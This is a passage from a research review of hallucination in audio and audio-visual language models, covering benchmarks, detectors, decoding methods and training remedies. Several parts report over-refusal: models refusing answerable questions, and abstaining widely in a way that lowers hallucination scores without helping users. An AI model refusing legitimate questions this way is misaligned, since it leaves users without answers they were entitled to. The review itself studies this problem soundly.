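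When asked directly about absent sounds, models reported hearing implausible ones 26% of the time on average and plausible ones 39% of the time. The paper says plausible sounds misled every model more often, but Qwen3-Omni was misled slightly less often by them.

Expectation is a good explanation for most of this difference, but there are others. The team used captions to decide which sounds were absent, and a plausible sound is more likely to be present but unmentioned. A plausible sound may also resemble a real one in the clip, in which case the model has misidentified that sound. Even if expectation is the cause, the comparison doesn't show whether the model learned it from text or from recordings in which the sounds occur together.

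Seth and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Omni gave confident false "yes" answers for 76.3% of plausible sounds and 23.7% of implausible ones. These percentages add up to 100, so they may instead be shares of all the confident false answers. If so, they would partly reflect how many false answers each kind of sound produced, and would be weaker evidence that plausibility makes the model more confident.

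### Questions that take the sound for granted

The wording of the question mattered much more than the plausibility of the sound. Questions that presupposed a sound raised the average acceptance rate from 26% to 76% for implausible sounds and from 39% to 82% for plausible ones. Audio Flamingo 3 accepted only 1.9% of implausible sounds when asked directly, so it could usually tell that they were absent, but it accepted 87.1% of them when the question presupposed them.

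Gemini 3 Pro made the same mistake with a recording of ocean waves. It correctly answered that no seagulls were audible, but when the team asked how far away the seagulls seemed, it described their distance. R1-AQA was an exception because it accepted most absent sounds as present with either wording.

Seth and colleagues argue that models answer without checking whether the sound exists. As evidence, they found that Qwen2.5-Omni paid less attention to the audio when answering questions that presuppose a sound. But a "how many" question also calls for a different kind of answer, which could change the attention by itself. The model may also have the relevant information but accept the question's premise anyway, as it would with most ordinary questions, whose premises are true.

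Asking the model to reason helped only with direct questions. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination rate for implausible sounds from 23.6% to 13.6% with direct questions, but raised it from 68.7% to 82.9% with questions that assumed the sound was present. The increase probably occurred because the model's reasoning started from the false premise and added detail to it.

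The team also trained the model to prefer, from pairs of answers, the one that matched the recording. When questions presupposed that a sound was present, the rate at which the model reported absent sounds fell to 39.0% for implausible sounds and 40.2% for plausible ones, so training can at least partly correct the tendency to accept a false premise. But with direct questions about plausible sounds, the rate rose from 28.3% to 33.2%, so learning to challenge the question did not remove the tendency to report sounds typical of a scene. Because all these questions concern absent sounds, the rates can't show whether the trained model also denied more real ones.

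### Sounds inferred from the picture

A model that processes video can guess a sound from what is visible. In an example from *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026), a model given video of a skateboarder crashing onto concrete may describe a heavy thud even if the soundtrack has none.

In an early study, *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models*, Nishimura, Nakada and Kondo (2024) gave a model called Video-LLaMA 1,000 videos with sound, asked it "What do you hear?" and checked the answers by hand. The abstract reports hallucinations in 332 answers, while the body gives 323. In the most common type, the model got the action right but the object wrong, such as describing someone playing a trumpet when the instrument was a tuba.

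Nishimura and colleagues concluded that the model ignored the sound and described the picture. But they didn't test the model on the soundtrack alone, and one answer mentioned a crying baby although no baby was visible. Many other answers replaced a rare instrument with a common one, which a language prior could explain equally well.

A classifier trained to find the false answers from the soundtrack and the text, without the picture, had an F1 of 87.9%. This suggests that the soundtracks usually contained enough evidence to reject the false descriptions, but the classifier could also have learned which phrases Video-LLaMA tended to get wrong.

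Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) report in *AVHBench* that Video-LLaMA's developers trained it without any audio data, so the rate of about one in three is mainly of historical interest.

#### Removing the picture

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the picture directly. They asked six models 2,290 questions about whether a visible object was making a sound. In half of the questions, the object was silent. They then repeated the questions with only the audio.

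| Model | Accuracy with picture | Accuracy without picture | "Yes" with picture | "Yes" without picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 61.3% | 64.1% | 75.5% | 67.5% |
| Video-LLaMA | 50.2% | 58.4% | 100% | 86.2% |
| ImageBind-LLM | 50.0% | 50.8% | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| OneLLM | 44.3% | 59.6% | 55% | 47.6% |
| ChatBridge | 32.8% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 31.0% |
| X-InstructBLIP | 16.3% | 34.4% | 77.0% | 61.9% |

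All six models were more accurate without the picture, and five answered "yes" less often. This is good evidence that pictures contribute to false reports, but they are not the only cause. ImageBind-LLM answered "yes" to almost everything even without a picture. ChatBridge answered "yes" more often without the picture, so its improvement can't come from falsely reporting fewer sounds. Some accuracies were also far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many answers were unusable.

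Training Video-LLaMA helped separate the effect of the picture from the effect of weak audio processing. Improving only the connection between the audio encoder and the language model raised its accuracy with the picture from 50.2% to 58.1%, and further training on questions about sounds and pictures raised it to 77.3%. The trained model was still more accurate without the picture, at 81.1%, so better audio processing reduced interference from the picture but didn't remove it.

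In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) found that accuracy on the same kind of question fell from 76.8% to 74.0% as they added video frames. The drop is small, but its direction is consistent with visual input being one cause of these errors.

Researchers trained models on videos with swapped soundtracks, so that the picture no longer predicted the sound. In one test, the video showed frogs while the soundtrack contained a woman speaking and a cat meowing. The comparison models described croaking, but the newly trained one described the woman and the cat. The training changed only the layer that passes audio features to the language model, so the encoder must already have captured enough information about those sounds, and the language model had not been using it properly.

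#### When speech changes the picture

Sound can also affect what models report about the picture. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used cooking videos to test whether speech leads models to make false claims about what is visible. When asked whether the speech matched the scene, Qwen3-Omni answered "yes" to every matching video and nearly every mismatched one, so its accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 93.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

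Qwen3-Omni's word error rate on these videos was only about 9%, so it had not simply misheard the speech. When asked whether a particular object was visible, it answered correctly 79.5% of the time with the soundtrack and 84.9% without it.

In another task, the model answered questions about whole events, some of which combined an action from the speech with an object from the picture. Removing the soundtrack raised accuracy from 74.3% to 87.1%. But removing the picture instead also raised it, to 80.3%, although the questions were about what was visible. The model could probably answer many of these questions from their wording alone, so this task is weaker evidence that speech misled it.

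In tests by Baid and colleagues, adding sound to questions about the picture raised accuracy from 61.5% to 77.2%, so they describe the problem as one-sided. Their questions came from AVHBench, which focuses on environmental sounds. Speech may mislead a model in ways that a siren or a barking dog does not, because it can name objects that aren't in view.

### Subtracting what the model expects

If a model answers from its prior, one remedy is to measure that prior and reduce its influence. *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (Hsu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced audio-aware decoding, which does this without retraining. At each step, the software scores every possible next word twice, once with the recording and once without it.

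The method relies on the split between language prior and acoustic evidence that Bayes' rule gives for a recogniser. In logarithms, where "text" stands for the question and the answer so far, the split for each candidate word y is:

log p(y | audio, text) = log p(y | text) + log p(audio | y, text) + constant

The left-hand side is the score with the recording, and the first term on the right, the prior, is the score without it. The constant is the same for every word and doesn't affect the choice, so subtracting one score from the other leaves the acoustic evidence:

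evidence = with − without

Soi and colleagues, who tested this and three other decoding methods, give the general formula for the adjusted score:

adjusted = γ·with − δ·without

Substituting "without + evidence" for "with" shows how much weight each part receives:

adjusted = (γ − δ)·without + γ·evidence

Hsu and colleagues set γ = 1 + α and δ = α. The prior then keeps its normal weight of 1, while the evidence has a weight of 1 + α.

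Suppose someone asks a model whether a dog is barking in a recording without a dog, and the model can only answer "yes" or "no". The scores below are invented and use α = 1, which gives γ = 2 and δ = 1.

| Word | Score with audio | Score without audio | Evidence | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| no | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 |

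Without the audio, the model gives "yes" a probability of 92%. With the audio, the probability falls to 62%, so the model still answers "yes". After the adjustment, it falls to 18%, and the model answers "no".

Under the formula, setting α = 1 leaves a model's bias toward "yes" in place, although Hsu and colleagues write that it effectively neutralises the bias. In the example, the prior still favours "yes" by 2.5 points, but the doubled evidence now favours "no" by 4.

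#### Why plausible sounds remain difficult

The team tested three models on questions about present and absent sounds. They chose the absent sounds at random in one set of questions, and in another they chose sounds that were plausible because they often occur with the real ones. The table shows accuracy with and without the adjustment. The team prompted the models to focus on the audio in both cases.

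| Model | Random, normal | Random, adjusted (α = 1) | Plausible, normal | Plausible, adjusted (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 59.4% | 76.2% | 46.9% | 46.0% |
| SALMONN-7B | 68.9% | 77.6% | 51.1% | 48.2% |
| SALMONN-13B | 67.8% | 74.9% | 52.1% | 51.4% |

The adjustment does improve performance on random sounds. The published figures for Qwen2-Audio imply that it correctly rejected about 67% of absent sounds after the adjustment, up from 27%, while its accuracy on present sounds fell only from about 92% to 86%. As the strength of the adjustment, α, rose from 0 to 2, the share of "yes" answers fell from 82.6% to 39.0%, and accuracy peaked at α = 1.5.

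For plausible sounds, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models rejected more absent sounds but also denied more real ones, and they were no better at telling the two apart, although Hsu and colleagues emphasise a higher F1 for "no" answers.

A likely explanation is that the subtraction removes only expectations that exist without the recording. If the question alone makes "yes" likely, that preference appears in both scores, so the subtraction can reduce it. But without the recording, the model has no information that the scene is a park. When the recording reveals the park, the model may become more likely to report a dog, and the formula amplifies that increase as if it were acoustic evidence of one. The success with random sounds is therefore good evidence of a bias from the question, but the method does little to correct expectations that come from the scene.

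Comparing a model's answers with and without audio also depends on what "without" means. Hsu and colleagues used a silent clip, while Soi and colleagues removed the audio. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) favours removing it when measuring a text prior (the model's tendency to give an answer based on the text alone), because silence can affect the result. If a model correctly answers "no" for a silent clip, subtracting that clip's score from the real recording's score pushes the final answer toward "yes".

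Similar methods exist for video. *MAD* (2026) has the model first judge whether a question depends on sound, picture or both, then weights the contrasts to match. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) compares each prediction with one based only on the question. It separates the changes due to sound, picture and their combination, then strengthens only the relevant one. These methods could reduce the model's tendency to expect sounds because of what it sees, an influence that audio-aware decoding was not designed to separate.

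### Training on descriptions of absent sounds

Most training captions describe only sounds that are present, so models get few examples in which the right answer is that a sound is missing. In *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, Kuan and Lee (2025) tested whether adding such examples would help, using a method they call LISTEN.

Kuan and Lee started with existing captions, such as "A woman talks nearby as water pours". A language model turned each caption into a description of the sounds present and a list of absent sounds, such as a passing car, birdsong and a barking dog. During training, the system learned to produce the same text from the recording instead of the caption. Kuan and Lee changed only the adapter between the audio encoder and the language model.

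The two training sets were the same size, so that any improvement couldn't come from having more data. One contained only descriptions of sounds that were present, and in the other, half the descriptions were of present sounds and half were of absent ones.

| Training data | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | F1 for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present sounds only | 66.3% | 74.8% | 55.2% |
| Present and absent sounds | 77.5% | 63.4% | 74.0% |

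If half the test questions were about present sounds, these figures imply that accuracy on absent sounds rose from about 42% to 64%, while accuracy on present sounds stayed at about 91%. The model had therefore become better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to answer "no". Its accuracy on a general audio question test also rose, from 81.5% to 84.3%.

The encoder and the language model did not change, so the improvement must come from how the adapter presents the audio to the language model. Some false reports are therefore due to a poor connection between the encoder and the language model, and a strong language prior doesn't make them inevitable.

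The source of the training text also mattered. When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the descriptions instead of the system's own language model, accuracy with present and absent sounds was only 52.6%. This was much worse, although Kuan and Lee conclude only that a more capable model brings no additional benefit. Training on examples of absent sounds is therefore not enough by itself. Text from the system's own language model may work better because the model can already produce that wording easily, so the adapter only has to learn about the sound.

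The language model chose the supposedly absent sounds without access to the recording, so some may have been present but missing from the caption. The results don't separate plausible sounds from random ones, so they don't show whether LISTEN helps where audio-aware decoding fails.

### Checking the audio behind each word

False reports do not seem to come simply from ignoring the recording. *From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) examined 495 clips that Audio Flamingo 3 had described. The model attended to the audio about as much when it invented a sound as when it reported a real one, but its attention could fall on different parts of the recording.

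This shows that the amount of attention is a poor test of whether a reported sound is real. The finding doesn't directly contradict Seth and colleagues, who used a different model to compare two kinds of question.

Sun and colleagues therefore built a detector that checks what the model has represented at the points it attended to:

1. Extract each sound event from the model's description, such as "water flows" or "goat baas".
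2. In a group of middle layers, find the three audio positions in each layer that received the most attention when the model wrote those words.
3. Compare the model's internal activity at each position with its activity when it processes written sound captions, and retrieve the most similar captions.
4. Count a vote for the event if any of those captions mentions a matching sound.
5. Flag the event as a hallucination if it has too few votes.

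For Audio Flamingo 3, the detector uses eight layers, so an event can receive up to 24 votes and needs at least five. In one example, the retrieved captions supported the flowing water but not the goat.

The retrieved captions are informative but imperfect. In a separate test with labelled sounds, the closest caption for Audio Flamingo 3 matched the right label about 49% of the time, compared with about 1% when the input was silence.

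The next table gives F1 scores for 500 AudioSet clips per model. The third column is the best result from detectors based on attention or the model's uncertainty. The last column is the score for flagging every event as invented, calculated from the share of events that were invented.

| Model | Invented events | Best other detector | New detector | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 38.7% | 59.9% | 74.7% | 55.8% |
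| Qwen2.5-Omni | 31.1% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 47.4% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 23.8% | 45.8% | 54.3% | 38.4% |

The other detectors were only slightly better than flagging everything, while the new one was clearly better for all three models. For Audio Flamingo 3, the new detector had a precision of 86.5% and a recall of 65.7%. It also had the highest F1 on a second collection, which contained household sounds.

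These scores are probably too optimistic because, according to the appendix, the team selected the test clips after inspecting outcomes. In the detection test, 51.0% of Audio Flamingo 3's descriptions contained an invented sound, compared with 34.0% in a separate sample from the same collection that the team used to test a remedy. Precision would be lower if invented sounds were less common.

The detector is also likely to miss some mistakes in perception. If the model's internal activity represents a car horn as a trumpet, the retrieved captions may mention trumpets and appear to confirm the error. The method is better suited to catching descriptions that don't match what the model has represented, a mismatch that expectation could cause.

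#### Silencing the relevant audio

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the audio the model attended to helped cause the false report. They silenced the parts of the recording that the model had attended to most when it mentioned the nonexistent goat, then had it describe the clip again. The new description left out the goat, but it also left out the water, which was actually in the recording.

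Changing part of the recording removed the goat from the model's report, which suggests that the model had not invented it from the language prior alone. But the same part also contributed to the correct report of water, so it wasn't just misleading noise. One example can't show how often invented sounds depend on a particular part of the audio.

To preserve real sounds, the team then silenced the positions linked to suspected hallucinations, except those behind events that the detector accepted. The table shows the percentage of reported sound types that were unsupported in the AudioSet descriptions.

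| Model | Normal decoding | Audio-aware decoding | Selective silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22.7% | 20.6% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.5% | 28.9% | 21.4% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 19.7% | 20.6% | 19.4% |

Selective silencing worked well for the first two models, and their descriptions also covered slightly more of the real sounds. For Step-Audio 2 mini, it barely reduced the false reports, and the share of real sounds mentioned fell from 30.5% to 27.8%. This model's false reports may depend less on particular moments in the audio, or the detector, which was also less accurate for this model, may have selected the wrong moments to silence.

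## Separating unsupported claims from wrong answers

Most tests of LALMs compare a model's answer with an answer key. This measures whether the answer is right, but it doesn't reliably detect hallucinations, which are claims without support. A model can give a wrong answer without making an unsupported claim, or add invented details to a right one.

HalluAudio, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, includes both unsupported claims and wrong answers. In one example, Kimi-Audio was asked what the speaker says in a clip that contained only noise, and it replied "I don't know." The reply is incomplete, because the ideal answer is that nobody speaks, but it contains nothing invented. Zhao and colleagues still list the reply as an error and call the case a semantic hallucination.

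Qwen2-Audio was asked whether the two voices in a clip overlap, which they do. It answered "yes" and added that the speakers talk from 0.00 to 2.39 seconds and then from 2.47 to 4.95 seconds. If each period belongs to one speaker, these times contradict the "yes". The answer still counts as correct because the scoring software checks only for keywords such as "yes".

Some researchers who label the answers of text models by hand already separate unsupported claims from wrong answers. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), annotators counted a wrong answer as an ordinary error if the model expressed uncertainty. *HalluScore* (2026) uses the term "partial hallucination" for a correct main answer with incorrect or unsupported details.

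Scoring against an answer key can also encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews influential benchmarks for text models and finds only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. On a yes-or-no question, a blind guess is right about half the time, while "I don't know" gets no points. Developers who choose models by these scores will therefore tend to favour those that guess.

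### How MISHAP-Bench works

Soi and colleagues designed MISHAP-Bench (September 2026) to measure whether responses are grounded, meaning fully supported by the relevant evidence. Its context questions are about the clip, and its knowledge questions ask for outside facts about a related topic.

The benchmark has 3,000 clips from six existing collections, with 1,000 each of music, environmental sound and speech. Each clip has a text description, usually a caption for music and sound and a transcript for speech. A language model first removed clips whose descriptions were too vague. Another model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, then used each clip and its description to write two context questions and two knowledge questions, for a total of 12,000. Each question uses one of seven strategies for provoking a hallucination.

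| Strategy | Category | What an example question does |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted premise | Context | Asks for the number of drum-kit hits when a guitar makes the percussive sounds |
| Absent premise | Context | Asks how often a cat meows in a clip with only a doorbell |
| False negation | Context | Claims that a speaker never names William, although the speaker does |
| Niche specifics | Knowledge | Asks for the exact date of the atomic strike that followed Hiroshima |
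| Unknowable provenance | Knowledge | Asks who recorded a clip of shattering glass, and with which microphone |
| False authority | Knowledge | Cites the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", which does not exist |
| False premise | Knowledge | Describes Alberta as a US state |

A model can avoid hallucinating on all of these by giving a supported answer, correcting the premise or abstaining, which means responding that it cannot establish the requested information. No single reference answer covers all these options, so each question has a rubric that describes which responses count as hallucinated and which as grounded. A language model drafted the rubrics.

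Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, acts as the judge:

1. It receives the question, the response, the description of the clip and the rubric, but not the audio.
2. It checks every claim in the response, including details that accompany a correct answer.
3. For a knowledge question, it can run up to three web searches.
4. It labels the whole response as grounded or hallucinated.

The hallucination rate is the share of responses labelled as hallucinated. One unsupported claim is enough for that label, so a long answer has more opportunities to fail than a short one.

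The instructions for knowledge questions classify some cautious responses as grounded and others as hallucinated. If a model guesses who recorded a clip and labels this as a guess, the response counts as grounded. But if it says that the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", an invented book, doesn't cover a topic, the response counts as hallucinated because it implies that the book exists.

#### The human annotators

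Seven graduate researchers, who could listen to the clips, checked 1,000 responses claim by claim and labelled them. Soi and colleagues used these labels to revise the rubrics and the judge's instructions, and gave the judge six of the labelled responses as examples. In their example of a revision, a question asks about violin technique in a clip of solo piano. A rubric that accepts only an explicit correction excludes the response "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", even though it makes no unsupported claim. The revised rubric would accept this response.

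The final judge agreed with the annotators on 90.1% of responses (Cohen's kappa of 0.797), while the annotators agreed with each other on about 94%. Adding the rubrics improved the judge most, while web search made little difference to its overall agreement with people.

These figures are probably too favourable, because Soi and colleagues measured agreement on the same responses they had used to tune the judge. The annotators could also see the rubrics while labelling, so a poor rubric could have led them and the judge to the same mistake.

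### Scoring older benchmarks again

Soi and colleagues also tested whether scoring responses against an answer key gives a different result from checking the claims in them. They took 1,000 responses to AHa-Bench and 1,000 to HalluAudio from eight open models, converted the original scores into hallucination rates, and compared these with labels from people and from their judge.

On both benchmarks, the original scorers gave much higher hallucination rates than the annotators did, while the judge's rates were close to the annotators'. Soi and colleagues attribute the original scorers' higher rates to responses that express uncertainty, correct a misleading premise or give an incomplete but supported answer.

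The examples that Cheng and colleagues published from AHa-Bench make this plausible. One question is whether a goat barks three times, and the answer key is "yes". Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the goat does not bark but bleats three times. The count is right and the correction is sensible, but the "no" contradicts the key.

Key-based scoring can also miss hallucinations, as the answer about overlapping voices shows. Since the original rates were too high overall, false alarms must have outnumbered misses. Misses may have been less common partly because yes-or-no questions tend to produce short answers, which leave little room for invented details.

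Part of the gap may come from the conversion. If it counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, it used a broader definition than Zhao and colleagues, who exclude ordinary failures of ability. The result is good evidence that error rates on these benchmarks overstate how often models make unsupported claims, but it depends on the definition Soi and colleagues gave their annotators.

### Results for ten models

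All ten models hallucinated on more than a third of the questions in MISHAP-Bench.

| Model | Context | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.2% | 23.9% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 48.6% | 24.4% | 36.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 55.5% | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 57.7% | 43.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.9% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Covo-Audio | 73.1% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.2% | 59.0% | 63.6% |
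| Audio Flamingo 3 | 65.2% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 73.1% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| MiMo-Audio | 78.5% | 71.1% | 74.8% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash dates from August 2026, while Qwen2.5-Omni is a small open model from 2025. Their overall rates are nearly the same, but they fail in different places.

| Clips | Qwen2.5-Omni, context | Gemini 3.7 Flash, context | Qwen2.5-Omni, knowledge | Gemini 3.7 Flash, knowledge |
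|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 56.8% | 73.6% | 38.5% | 35.2% |
| Environmental sound | 50.6% | 62.6% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| Speech | 37.2% | 9.5% | 18.1% | 19.9% |

Overall, every model hallucinated most on music and least on speech, with environmental sound in between. Soi and colleagues suggest that words make a false premise easier to detect. If a question is based on the premise that a speaker never mentions William, the name in the recording directly contradicts it. Checking a claim about an instrument, by contrast, requires interpreting the sound.

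On knowledge questions, by contrast, nine of the ten models (all but Qwen2-Audio) hallucinated more when the clip was speech than when it was environmental sound. For speech clips, eight models also did worse on knowledge questions than on context questions. This makes sense, because a model can understand every word of a sentence about Alberta without knowing which country Alberta is in.

The strategies also differed greatly in difficulty. Questions that cited an invented source produced hallucinations in 12.5% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's responses and 95.2% of MiMo-Audio's. False negation was the easiest context strategy for nine models, perhaps because a model can reject it by reporting what is audible, while rejecting a cat that isn't in the recording requires it to detect that something is missing.

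### Fewer hallucinations without more knowledge

A model can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining more often. Suppose it answers 100 questions and makes unsupported claims in 40 of the answers. If it declines half the questions at random, its expected hallucination rate across all 100 questions falls from 40% to 20%, although the answers it still gives are just as likely to contain unsupported claims. It also gives half as many good answers, on average.

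This effect is large for Qwen2.5-Omni, which abstained on roughly three-quarters of the knowledge questions about environmental sound and speech. It hallucinated on 15.2% of the sound questions and 18.1% of the speech questions. Abstentions contain no specific factual claims, so nearly all the hallucinations must come from the remaining quarter of its responses. Roughly 60% to 70% of those responses were therefore hallucinations.

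Abstaining works especially well for questions that nobody could answer from the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinated on 1.4% of questions about a recording's unknowable provenance, compared with 34.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But on questions with a false premise, Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinated 54.6% of the time and Gemini 25.8%.

#### Knowing the sound but not when to abstain

A model may fail to abstain even when it can interpret the recording correctly. Kuan and Lee (2026) tested this in *AQUA-Bench* with multiple-choice questions. They first asked models to identify a sound, then removed the right answer from the options and added "None of the above". They scored a model on the altered question only if it had answered the original correctly.

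Qwen2.5-Omni identified 96.4% of the animal sounds, but when the right animal was missing from the options, it chose "None of the above" only 20.5% of the time. For Audio Flamingo 3, the figures were 77.5% and 0.7%. Failure to recognize the sounds can't explain these results, because the models had just identified the same animals. Telling the models when to choose "None of the above" helped all of them, so the multiple-choice format may itself encourage models to pick an animal.

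Allowing a model to abstain can also make it refuse too often. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio questions about passages read by a synthetic voice. The model invented answers to 92.5% of the unanswerable questions. Adding one sentence that allowed it to abstain reduced this to 17.5%, but the model then refused 61.7% of the answerable questions.

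The same sentence had a much weaker effect in a second test, which used human readers and different questions. Invented answers fell from 94.0% to 69.8%, and the model refused only 0.7% of the answerable questions. To separate the effects of voice and questions, the team asked identical questions about synthetic and human readings of the same passages. With permission to abstain, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 78.6% of the unanswerable questions when the voice was synthetic and 72.2% when it was human, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the change therefore comes from the questions. People had written the second test's unanswerable questions to look answerable.

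A model can be very consistent about whether it invents an answer. For 92% of the unanswerable questions, Qwen2-Audio either answered in all ten attempts or abstained in all ten. Looking for disagreement between attempts therefore predicted when the model would invent an answer no better than chance. A classifier that used the model's internal activity before it wrote the first word did better. Given one unanswerable question that the model would answer and one that it would not, the classifier ranked them correctly about 77% of the time.

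This could help a system decide when to abstain, but the evidence is preliminary. The test had only 25 unanswerable questions on which the model did not invent answers, and the team reported the best of 16 versions of the classifier.

### Four decoding methods

Soi and colleagues also tested whether changing how a model chooses its words reduces hallucinations. All four methods they compared subtract a second set of word scores from the normal ones, but they obtain the second set differently:

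- Audio-aware decoding removes the recording.
- Visual contrastive decoding, which researchers developed for images, adds noise to the recording.
- Minimal test-time intervention (MTI) adds the instruction "Ignore Audio", but only when the model is uncertain about the next word.
- Decoding by contrasting layers (DoLa) takes the scores from an earlier layer of the model.

The table gives overall hallucination rates for the eight models whose internal scores the team could access. The last row is the average of the rows above it.

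| Model | Normal | Audio-aware | Visual contrastive | MTI | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.1% | 35.9% | 38.3% | 35.7% | 38.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.5% | 32.8% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.6% | 49.0% | 48.3% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Covo-Audio | 61.3% | 43.6% | 61.9% | 68.3% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.6% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 63.6% | 62.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 64.2% | 48.9% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
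| Step-Audio 2 mini | 71.8% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| MiMo-Audio | 74.8% | 56.0% | 74.5% | 75.3% | 76.7% |
| Average | 59.5% | 48.6% | 58.2% | 61.2% | 58.9% |

Only audio-aware decoding lowered the overall rate for every model, by between 0.2 and 18.8 percentage points. Some of this reduction may come from an added instruction to focus on the audio, which the paper describes for audio-aware decoding but not for normal decoding. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the subtraction.

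A small overall change in hallucination rate can also hide large changes in opposite directions. With audio-aware decoding, Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination rate on context questions fell from 37.2% to 25.2% for speech but rose from 50.6% to 64.4% for environmental sound. Visual contrastive decoding also reduced context hallucinations about speech for all eight models, while MTI and DoLa increased them for all eight. The effects of visual contrastive decoding elsewhere were mixed. MTI may fail because it acts only when a model is uncertain, and models can make false claims with high confidence.

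#### Hallucination rates and accuracy

A lower hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean more right answers. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the same four methods. Two of their three models also appear in MISHAP-Bench. The table compares audio-aware decoding's effect on hallucinations with its effect on accuracy on MMAR, a test of reasoning about complex recordings.

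| Model | Accuracy on MMAR | Hallucination rate on MISHAP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 45.1% → 54.3% | 36.1% → 35.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 60.8% → 61.0% | 64.2% → 48.9% |

Qwen2.5-Omni became more accurate but hallucinated almost as much as before, while Audio Flamingo 3 hallucinated less with little gain in accuracy. The kinds of errors they made may explain the difference. Across all the multiple-choice tests, about two-thirds of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors were guesses, refusals or false statements that it had received no audio. Correcting these raises accuracy, but many of them would not count as hallucinations in MISHAP-Bench. Almost all of Audio Flamingo 3's errors were confident assertions without reasons. The model can correct such an error on MISHAP-Bench just by no longer making the claim, but on a multiple-choice test it has to find the right option.

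The gains in accuracy also depend on the setup. Lin and colleagues found that audio-aware decoding raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on another test, MMAU, from 67.8% to 71.6%, but *Temporal Contrastive Decoding* (2026) reports a slight fall for the same model and test.

### What a hallucination rate of 36.5% means

Soi and colleagues designed the questions to mislead, so Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of 36.5% doesn't estimate how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use. Seth and colleagues found that misleading wording can greatly increase false reports. Users sometimes ask questions with false premises, but MISHAP-Bench doesn't measure how often.

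The benchmark also lacks a separate set of ordinary questions to show whether a model abstains too often. Some of its "niche" questions have well-known answers. For example, the atomic strike after Hiroshima hit Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, and a model that declines to give the date is grounded but unhelpful.

Because the evidence is a text description, the judge may also count a real sound as a hallucination if the description omits it, as in the captioning test by Huang and colleagues. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) gives a rule for text models that would avoid this by not counting a detail as a hallucination just because the reference omits it. But in audio, the same rule could also leave invented sounds uncounted. Soi and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions may omit audible details and suggest richer annotations and judges that can process the audio.

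This limitation could explain part of the difference between speech and other sounds. The judge has better evidence for speech because a transcript records nearly all the words in a clip, while a caption rarely lists every sound. The ordering also doesn't hold on every test, since speech had the lowest accuracy in HalluAudio.

The judge adds further uncertainty because it disagreed with people on about one response in ten. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni differ by 0.4 percentage points, which is too little to rank them, but judging error could not plausibly explain the 38-point difference between Gemini and MiMo-Audio.

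The 36.5% is therefore best read as the share of Gemini's responses to misleading questions in which the judge found at least one unsupported claim. This makes the benchmark more useful for comparing how models handle the same kind of misleading question than for predicting how often a user will get a false answer. The rates for each strategy are often more informative than the total. For example, a developer whose users ask about written sources would learn more from MiMo-Audio's 95.2% on invented sources than from its overall 74.8%.

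## False content in generated speech, restored recordings and music

Systems that output sound can also add, change or leave out content. Text-to-speech software has to follow a script. Speech enhancement software, which removes noise from recordings, has to preserve the speaker's words and voice. Sound effect and music generators have to follow instructions, but the instructions usually leave most details open, so the generator has to invent them.

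### How a synthetic voice loses its place

Many text-to-speech models generate speech one audio token at a time, and even ten words may need hundreds of tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*). The model therefore has to keep track of which word it has reached. If it moves ahead too soon, it skips words, and if it fails to move on, it may repeat words or add new ones. The voice can still sound natural, because each token fits the ones before it.

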